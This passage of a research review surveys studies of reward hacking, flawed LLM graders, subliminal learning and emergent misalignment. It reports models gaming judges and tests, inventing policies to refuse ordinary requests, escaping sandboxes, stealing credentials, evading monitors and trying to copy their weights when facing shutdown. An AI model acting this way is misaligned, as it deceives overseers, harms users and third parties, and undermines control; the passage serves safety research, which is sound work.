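Llama and Gemma judges, which took no part in the training, also accepted more of the model's wrong answers afterward, so the model had learned more than the quirks of its own judgment. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted more of them too, with its rate rising from 57 to 77 percent. Zhou examined 255 wrong answers that judges from all three families accepted only after training. For 117 of those problems, none of the three had accepted the model's earlier answer. Zhou's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer can assess only how plausible an answer looks, and different judges find similar things plausible. Making the judge write its own answer first removes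 most of the problem, which suggests that it could already spot the errors.

Zhou made the task artificially difficult by switching off the model's usual reasoning and telling it to return only a final answer and a short trace. This kept accuracy near 20 percent and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which limited it to about 79 points, and it reached 74. When the model was free to reason, it got about 84 percent right and the gap was 9 points. The effect is also less consistent than the main result suggests. With Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, approval rose without a rise in accuracy in three of five runs, and the other two showed no sign of the effect.

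### What models learned from judges that reason

One response to these failures is to use a judge that reasons at length before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using open-ended requests, which have no correct answer to compare with. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a stronger model in place of human judgment, in this case OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, used those judges to train three other models with GRPO, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

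Models trained against judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually got almost perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. This rise and fall is familiar from reward models. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

With judges that reasoned, a model trained from Llama-3.1-8B stopped answering, although scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. The rising scores made it seem that these judges had solved the problem, until Liu and colleagues read the model's outputs. Asked for an essay about habits worth changing, the model refused, saying that platform policy forbade writing text. It added a line marking the end of the response and an assessment that called the refusal correct and well explained. Then it made up a policy that prohibited exactly this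 request. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy.

The judges' instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because Liu and colleagues had seen similar outputs in earlier trials. Further changes to the instructions did not help. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time, which placed this small model above Gemini 2.5. On the benchmark's harder general prompts, the model scored 39 percent. A version trained with a judge that compared two answers at a time scored 86 percent on those prompts by inserting extra requirements that GPT-4.1 mistook for the user's own.

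The models learned this only with a particular kind of judge. The small judges had been trained on the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, and outputs that fooled them tended to fool gpt-oss-120b too. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those examples, the models exploited only the small judge and did badly with the stronger one. The two other starting models also did not reach the same level on Arena-Hard. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for using a second, stronger judge as a safeguard, which is a common practice. Agreement between the two judges is good evidence of quality only if they don't make the same mistakes, and in this case reading the outputs revealed the problem.

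### Models that hardly learned to cheat

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a largely failed attempt to train models to cheat. The research group, which works on open models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computed the expected results. Each problem description contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The group then tried many forms of RL on Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8 and 14 billion parameter versions.

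The models learned to exploit the graders very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the flawed grader's score and a secure grader's score grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. The gap overstates the cheating, because many of the wrongly accepted programs were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

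EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to cheat on one coding problem do not readily cheat on others. Its fine-tuning experiments, which trained models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others, are consistent with this. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model both succeeded in about 35 percent of cases. When not asked, GPT-OSS used them about 25 percent of the time and Qwen less than 5 percent. Models that are equally able to find exploits can evidently differ in how often they use them unasked, and a result from one family of models may not hold for another.

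The exposure score is another possible explanation, though EleutherAI did not measure it. A lone "{" can earn a reward on any problem whose judge has that flaw. With 26 exploits spread over 750 problems, each works on only a few problems, and a model has to discover the exploit on one of them before training can reinforce it. Rates were also low in other tests. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, described by Gupta and Joshi, models could overwrite the program that tested them, but RL alone led only two of eight to do so.

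### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

Several studies have found that training still works when the grader makes a surprising number of errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to write code and corrupted some of the test results. They randomly selected groups of attempts at the same problem and swapped passes and failures throughout each group. Without corruption, the model's score on new problems rose from 0.49 to about 0.89. Corrupting up to 20 percent of groups lowered the final score by less than 1 percentage point on average, and corrupting 30 percent lowered it by about 2. The uncertainty is larger than these differences, and the true loss at 20 percent could be almost 3 points. At 40 percent and above, the score fell substantially.

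The reason is that inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, then

average advantage = (1 − 2p) × correct advantage

With p at 20 percent, the average update to the model is still in the right direction but only 60 percent as strong as it should be. At 50 percent, it is zero. Inverting individual programs' results does more harm, because it can make one failed attempt look better than seven equally bad ones. Inverting the results of 10 percent of programs lowered the best score from 0.90 to 0.86.

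A similar calculation applies to any grader that errs at random. If a false negative is a correct answer that the grader rejects, then on average

reward for a correct answer − reward for a wrong answer = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If a grader accepts every correct answer and a random half of the wrong ones, the difference between the two acceptance rates is still 0.5. The grader accepts no kind of wrong answer more often than another, so the model has no trick to learn, and answering correctly remains the best way to earn a reward. Learning takes longer because the signal is weaker. If the difference drops below zero, so that the grader accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, training favors wrong answers.

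Systematic grading errors depend on some feature of the output, which the model can learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, starting with a perfect grader and adding one fault at a time. Both models started at about 20 percent correct. The table gives their accuracy after training.

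| Fault in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two rows differ because of what else the model does when it uses the word. When it used "Certainly", it mostly then worked through the sum properly. As every output came to open that way, the grader accepted nearly everything, so the outputs in each group all had the same score and learning stopped at a mediocre level. Outputs with "python" tended to contain code followed by a made-up result. Rewarding the word therefore also rewarded guessing, and the models lost the arithmetic skill they had.

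As with the empty answers, the flaw did damage only if the model came across it. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" on these problems, and it learned as if the grader had no flaw. The exploit also has to be reliable, since the model did not adopt it when the grader accepted "python" only half of the time. The selection rule predicts this, because correct answers always pass and eventually displace a trick that works half of the time.

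A grader with a lower overall false-positive rate can even produce worse results. Egashira and colleagues restricted the grader that accepted near misses to errors on one side of the correct number, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the grader now pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

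Some grading errors are systematic but hard for a model to exploit. The wrong programs that pass MBPP's tests seem to be errors of this kind, since Zhang's models did not produce more of them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Zhu and Kang used the model's own mistakes as wrong reference answers. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were, without a sudden collapse. The survey concludes that the most important factor is whether the model can find and reproduce an error, and that the error rate matters less.

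That conclusion fits the controlled experiments well, but the evidence behind it is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Models also differ in how much random noise they tolerate. In one experiment the survey describes, Qwen2.5-7B lost only about 4 points when the grader gave inverted rewards on 40 percent of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent.

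False negatives are usually less dangerous, because they withhold rewards from good answers instead of giving them to bad ones. But systematic ones can teach odd habits. Egashira and colleagues built a grader that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept to English and learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to err. Both models went on to learn the arithmetic, so checking only their final answers would not have revealed a problem.

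## Experiments on fine-tuning with data that passed a filter

When a developer uses a grader only to filter examples before training, the model cannot learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses by trial and error, as it can in RL. But supervised fine-tuning teaches a model whatever the approved outputs have in common, including traits the filter doesn't check.

### What filters select besides quality

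A quality classifier that compares documents with a trusted collection does not simply pick the most similar ones. Nait Saada and colleagues point out that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks documents by a ratio:

how common such a document is in the trusted collection ÷ how common it is on the web

Suppose formal essays make up 2 percent of the trusted collection and 0.1 percent of the web, while plain explanations make up 30 percent of the collection and 10 percent of the web. The ratio of the two shares is 20 for essays and 3 for explanations, so essays rank higher, even though explanations are far more common in the collection. A strict filter therefore exaggerates whatever sets the collection apart from ordinary text.

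Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective parts of a web crawl, using filters that picked text resembling a trusted collection. Accuracy on school science questions generally rose as the filters became stricter. With most of the collections, however, the models eventually got worse at predicting the collection's own text. The researchers conclude that such filters are useful mainly for removing bad text. These experiments were on pretraining, whereas fine-tuning sets are much smaller and more uniform. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that these filters may also discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

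LLM judges used as filters are also biased. Reward models overrate length and confident wording, but LLM judges vary in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five LLM judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three favored the longer answer, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model leaned towards the shorter one, at −0.12, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five usually chose the longer one, correctly.

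Some judges also favor their own answers, which matters when a developer uses a model to filter its own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own answers, nine marked them down, and three showed no clear bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found little or no self-preference in GPT, Claude and Mistral models on most criteria, though most models showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries.

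A judge may favor its own answers because they are better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each judge with human raters and six unrelated judges. Most judges still favored answers from their own model or model family more than the human raters and unrelated judges did. The studies disagree, which suggests that developers should measure the bias of the particular judge they use.

### Whether models take on a filter's bias

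The evidence that models inherit such biases from filtered data is thin. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that contained planted biases but still scored well with LLM judges. The model learned to write similarly biased answers to new questions. With one judge, training on 50 biased answers raised the model's average score from 8.06 to 8.46, while training on just 10 clean answers raised it to about 8.85.

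*Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that two Llama models that strongly favored their own summaries did so less after fine-tuning, especially on text written by people. Their preference for machine-written summaries over human ones also weakened, even when the training text came from other models. These results cover how the models judge text, and their writing could change differently. A more direct test would filter the same outputs with a biased and an unbiased judge, then train a model on each selection.

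### Errors that look like good answers

Bad answers that get past a filter tend to be those that most resemble good answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of subtle and obvious errors. The OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor. The subtle ones contained more technical detail and were harder to notice.

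Researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either wrong or correct advice, then asked them 44 questions designed to elicit bad behavior. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong advice gave such answers. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad outputs leads to bad behavior on other subjects.

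On average, training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The scoring may explain some of this difference, because it classed absurd or satirical answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those answers. The result is therefore good evidence that subtle errors cause misalignment, but only weak evidence that they cause more of it than obvious errors do.

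A filter that catches only obvious errors can leave many subtle ones in the training set. Suppose 40 of every 100 candidate answers are wrong, half of them obviously and half subtly. The filter removes the 20 obvious errors, so 20 of the remaining 80 answers, or 25 percent, are subtly wrong. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, 25 percent bad data was enough to cause misalignment. With insecure code, it took 75 percent, and the effect was mild.

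The researchers tested only a few mixtures and warn that smaller shares of bad data might also do harm. They had found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, that is strongest on text spoken by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, even though the models still showed no misalignment on the 44 questions.

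Wang and colleagues use this feature to explain how fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars could affect its answers about money. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character because this makes those answers more likely, and it also strengthens the character's other habits.

The wrong answers came from a model told to answer incorrectly, so the training data may have carried traces of that instruction. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with RL, using graders that rewarded inaccurate answers. This model became misaligned too, although it received only scores and had no examples to copy. But those graders favored wrong answers, while an ordinary filter only fails to catch some of them. Scattered honest mistakes may not suggest any particular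 character and could have a much weaker effect.

Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code removed almost all of the measured misalignment from the model trained on insecure code. Good data later in training might therefore hide or undo the effect of bad data that passed an earlier filter. Wang and colleagues also warn that someone could deliberately misalign a model with wrong answers that look innocent enough to get past safeguards against malicious data.

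### Honest answers to a prompt that encouraged cheating

Even a filter that removes every bad answer may leave something unwanted in the data. In August 2025, researchers tested this with simple programming problems that each came with one incorrect test, which a program could pass only by treating it as a special case. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28 percent of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones and deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 examples.

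After fine-tuning, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before. When the researchers instead left the encouragement in the training prompts, training on the same honest answers made cheating less common. Removing the encouragement led to almost as much cheating as training only on hacks with the encouragement left in. This last comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model trained on hacks with the encouragement in place can learn to cheat only when told to.

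The researchers attributed the effect to the written reasoning that preceded each answer. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. Training with the encouragement removed from the prompt taught the model to think about the tests without being told to, and that reasoning sometimes led to a hack.

This explanation is also the main reason to doubt that the data was clean. The filter had checked only the final programs, and much of the reasoning still concerned the tests. Training on the programs alone would show whether the reasoning was responsible. The researchers agreed that this would be valuable but had not done it. Undetected hacks are a less likely explanation, because the researchers checked the examples by hand and removed two or three that their LLM judge had missed. They also saw the effect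 in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge.

Among other models, the same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every case, the model cheated more than it did after training with the encouragement left in. The reasoning in the data introduces the idea of cheating to a model whose own reasoning seldom includes it, while the honest endings have more effect on a model that cheats often. The researchers thought this mechanism was almost certainly not why released models cheat.

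### Traits carried by harmless-looking data

A stricter filter could have caught many of the reasoning texts, because they mentioned tests. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from data in which a reader would see no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter rejects any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. After fine-tuning on the remaining lists, a "student" model names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before.

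In the original experiments, this worked reliably only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling the teacher to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal structure can imitate those numbers most easily by shifting its own activity in the same direction, which also makes it love cats. In another model, that direction has different effects on numbers. When Blank and colleagues shifted the activity of the model OLMo toward a trait, it became worse at predicting number lists from a Qwen model with the same trait.

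A shared base model now seems very helpful but not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. For each pairing, they ran many versions of the experiment and compared the students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student became more likely than every control to name the teacher's favorite animal, and the median increase in that probability among those students.

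| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

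Transfer between different models did occur, but it was usually much weaker. In Pythia, the strongest cases often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability. The models were small and their preferences were simple, mostly for animals, so the effect sizes may not carry over to larger models or to traits such as dishonesty.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights of a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues did observe it under full fine-tuning, but in a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters. The effect can also depend on the prompt. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, one version of the Qwen student mentioned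 wolves in 50 percent of its answers when researchers used the same system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's request) as in training. With no system prompt, it mentioned them in 13 percent, close to the original model's 9 percent.

Removing the most revealing parts of the data does not reliably help. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a measure of the teacher's hidden trait in the student rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples. When the researchers excluded from training the first word or word piece in each example where the teacher departed from the student's original model, the measure still reached 7.1 at 60,000 examples.

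Developers often meet the condition that the teacher and student share a base model. This is always the case when a company trains a model on that model's own filtered outputs, and OpenAI has reused model outputs in its fine-tuning data. If the teacher already has an unwanted trait, a filter that reads each example separately may be unable to stop the student from acquiring it. The experiments don't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers deliberately gave the teachers their traits.

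### Missed hacks that return during reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model on filtered examples before starting RL, so an exploit that passes the filter can spread. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file with the problem and the file with the test that checks its answer, so it can pass by solving the problem, changing the target or making the test accept anything.

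Khalifa and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions. Their study, unlike *School of Reward Hacks*, did not deliberately collect examples of cheating, but o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. The researchers then applied a common filter, keeping every solution that passed its test. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2 percent (fewer than 200) were hacks.

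RL alone had led only two of eight models to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six on the filtered examples and then gave them the same RL. At the start of RL these models still almost never cheated, so an evaluation then would have found little wrong. But Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to exploit the test during RL, and in the final evaluation they cheated on more than 96 percent of problems.

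This result could be explained by the exposure score from Lyu and colleagues' experiments, as a few examples may make an exploit just common enough for RL to reinforce it. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their exploits, but this one passed through an ordinary filter.

Not every model was susceptible. Llama-3.1-8B cheated close to 0 percent of the time, and two smaller models stayed below 20 percent. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, cheated more when hacks made up a larger share of the data than in the original dataset. When it was fine-tuned on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks, it eventually cheated about 80 percent of the time in all three cases, and larger shares only made this happen sooner. The 5 percent version contained just 100 hacks, fewer than the original dataset, which suggests that their share of the data mattered more than their number.

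The cheating also extended to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues had a language model identify which of the programs that passed the visible tests had cheated. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share that cheated rose from 3 percent before any of this training to 38 percent after RL. In the arithmetic game, this model had rewritten the test, but on HumanEval the models copied expected values from the visible tests into their programs. They had evidently learned something more general than a single method of cheating, though only within programming.

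Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacks from the examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, then repeated the same RL. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model learned to solve about 78 percent of the problems, more than with any other remedy they tried. Removing the hacks required an exact check of every solution against the original problem. This is easy in an arithmetic game, but developers have no exact check for many real tasks and rely on imperfect graders instead.

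## Experiments on whether rewarded cheating spreads into wider behavior

In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, a model that learned to rewrite a test in an arithmetic game went on to cheat on ordinary programming problems. This shows that cheating can spread, but only from one kind of programming to another. Researchers disagree about what happens on less similar tasks, where there is no test to pass.

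Rewarding a model for cheating might worsen its character in general, making it more willing to deceive people, harm them or resist control. Or it might only teach the model a habit that rarely appears except when something is scoring its work. Both hypotheses predict cheating on coding tasks, so distinguishing between them requires tests of other kinds of behavior.

### Harmless examples of gaming a metric

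Wang and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on incorrect advice can make a model broadly misaligned, but such advice is harmful in itself. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues tested whether cheating has the same effect when it hurts nobody. They had GPT-4o write 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 kinds of task. In each, a user asks for something like an email or a simple function and explains how they will score it, and the assistant gives a poor answer that scores well. If the user scores a thank-you note by counting grateful phrases, for instance, the assistant fills the note with them. The researchers then used GPT-4o to remove dialogues with harmful or dishonest content.

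Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on these dialogues. The models then gamed metrics that had not appeared in training. They preferred graders who were likely to overlook poor work, and when asked to write their own reward function, they tended to write one that gave the maximum score. In a chess game played through a computer's command line, a trained model tried to hack the game 94 percent of the time. When the prompt told it to hack, it succeeded 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent before fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this drop to the format of the training data, which had only one exchange per dialogue, because a control model trained on honest answers also got worse.

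GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to metrics. It produced plans for totalitarian regimes, claims that AIs should rule over humans, and encouragement for a user to poison her husband. When told it was about to be shut down, it sometimes tried to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it tried to copy itself more often.

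Training GPT-4.1 on the full variety of tasks caused the wider misalignment, even when the researchers diluted the data heavily with ordinary dialogues, but training it only on the coding tasks did not. This is some evidence that RL on coding tasks alone might be fairly safe, although developers also train models on many other kinds of task.

These results favor the strong reading, but they come from supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. A model that imitates an assistant who cheats on everything from poems to emails may take on that assistant's character, which is how Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment. A model that discovers an exploit for itself in RL could learn something different. Taylor and colleagues also note that their tasks were simpler than the ones models hack in practice.

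### Cheating that open models learned through reinforcement learning

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that cheating learned in RL can also spread into wider behavior. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which no honest solution could pass. The prompt described possible exploits, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so on nearly every problem.

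The researchers then tested the models on tasks unrelated to programming. An automated auditor put them through 101 scenarios designed to bring out bad behavior. In another test, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misalignment. In a third, a model working as a trading assistant could invent a legal violation by a human colleague, which would lead the firm to expand the AI's role. Misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to.

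Jose and Stastny think training a model to hack rewards can make it misbehave in other ways because models already associate reward hacking with misalignment from their pretraining text. They could not remove that text, so they tested whether adding a new association would have a similar effect. They fine-tuned Llama on about 19,000 synthetic documents in which reward hackers judge moral questions by consequences, then trained it to hack. Its answers to moral questions became substantially more consequentialist. Neither the documents nor the training to hack had this effect alone. The traits a model picks up from learning to cheat may therefore depend on the text about cheating in its training data, which would make results vary between models.

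In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. The researchers trained four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families on coding problems with three known exploits. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to hack under most training settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent.

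Their overall score is the average rate of misaligned behavior on six tests. The most misaligned of the models that received hints in the prompt scored between 4.0 and 6.4 percent. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned about the exploits from synthetic documents instead, and one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo reached 12.8 percent. That score came mostly from one test, in which the model framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials. It misbehaved in at most 5.5 percent of trials on any other test. A control trained without exploits also drifted slightly towards misalignment, so hacking may not account for all of the misalignment. In two of the four models, the documents had raised the score before RL began.

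A separate team found even less evidence that hacking leads to broader misalignment. It trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wider variety of hackable coding tasks, without giving them hints or documents about the exploits. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in unfamiliar environments. Yet they scored about zero on the six misalignment tests from Anthropic's 2025 experiment, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Neither model is immune to emergent misalignment, since both developed it after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code.

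The team concluded that its models had learned a set of tricks and only a slight preference for using them. In new environments, the models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped. They seldom searched for the file that determined their reward, but the few times they found it, they exploited it successfully. A model with a strong general drive for reward would presumably have searched more.

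These experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results conflict. The models had different pretraining, some received hints or documents about hacking, and some trained on a few exploits that always worked while others needed a wide range. Failed attempts may also be underreported. One researcher who commented on the negative result described several private attempts to produce misalignment by rewarding cheating that failed and went unpublished.

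### A large model trained on hackable production tasks

All of these experiments used open models and fairly small amounts of RL. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger experiment, in which it trained a model the size of its Opus models with large-scale RL on 80 production environments it knew were hackable. An environment is a set of tasks with their tools and graders, and a production environment is one built for training real models. Anthropic considers the experiment a plausible stand-in for what its normal training might look like without its work to prevent and detect hacking.

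The resulting model, which the researchers called Hacker-Opus, did much worse things than tamper with tests. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials, and attacked internal and third-party systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside company's systems after describing them as real, even though its instructions ruled out targets outside the exercise. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

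The model this training started from never made an unauthorized attack. Anthropic therefore considers reward hacking a plausible contributor to the real cybersecurity incidents of 2026. The comparison is good evidence that the training caused the attacks, but the later model had also had far more RL of every kind. A better control would be a copy of the starting model trained for as long on repaired versions of the same environments.

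These results are hard to explain as a set of coding tricks, because a habit of skipping tests wouldn't lead a model to steal credentials or advise on weapons. But they don't fit the strong reading well either. The model appeared aligned when an evaluation had no clear grader, or no harmful action that would earn a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence of self-preservation, research sabotage, or reward-seeking beyond the current task. When the model misbehaved, it wrote reasoning that expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well.

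The behavior therefore included many kinds of harm but occurred only in a narrow range of situations. In *School of Reward Hacks*, by contrast, GPT-4.1 talked about dictatorship and tried to copy itself when nobody had offered it a score. Anthropic chose environments that it knew to be hackable, so its experiment indicates what a high rate of hacking can do but provides little evidence about the effect of an occasional hack in otherwise sound training.

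### How to measure reward-seeking

Hacker-Opus's written reasoning suggests that it acted on what it believed its grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some concept of its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it thinks will score well.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model that skips every difficult test out of habit is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it predicts that good behavior will score well. That makes it hard to detect, because when the grader rewards what the developers want, it acts identically to a model that does what the developers want.

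The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, separate the two by changing what the model believes. One of their tests concerns two ways of building a list in the programming language Python, a compact "comprehension" and a longer loop. Neither is better, so the choice depends on taste. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
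2. Fine-tune a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and count how often each writes comprehensions.

In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they call the difference between the two copies the grader gap:

grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards them − rate of comprehensions when the grader rewards loops

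If the first copy writes comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points. A model that followed users instead would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants, because a model may otherwise assume that everyone wants the same thing. In an early trial, the researchers gave a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. If the documents give only one party's preference, a model that starts writing comprehensions could be trying to please either the grader or the user.

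When they average over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues compare log-odds instead of percentages:

log-odds = log(rate ÷ (1 − rate))

Measuring changes in log-odds gives more weight to those near the limits of 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 50 to 60 percent adds about 0.4 to the log-odds, while a rise from 89 to 99 percent adds about 2.5.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then tested whether they could use the gaps to tell whom each version was trained to please. This worked for all three versions on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favored the grader and this version had learned its new preference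 least well.

### How the grader gap grew during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from an RL run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so none of the checkpoints is the model OpenAI released. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

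The average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one in every pairing that included the grader. The average gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little. The later checkpoints are therefore unlikely to have simply become better at absorbing documents, which should have widened all the gaps. The growth was clear on the short Python tasks and one set of agentic tasks, but weaker and mixed on two other sets.

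The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than coding style. A model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

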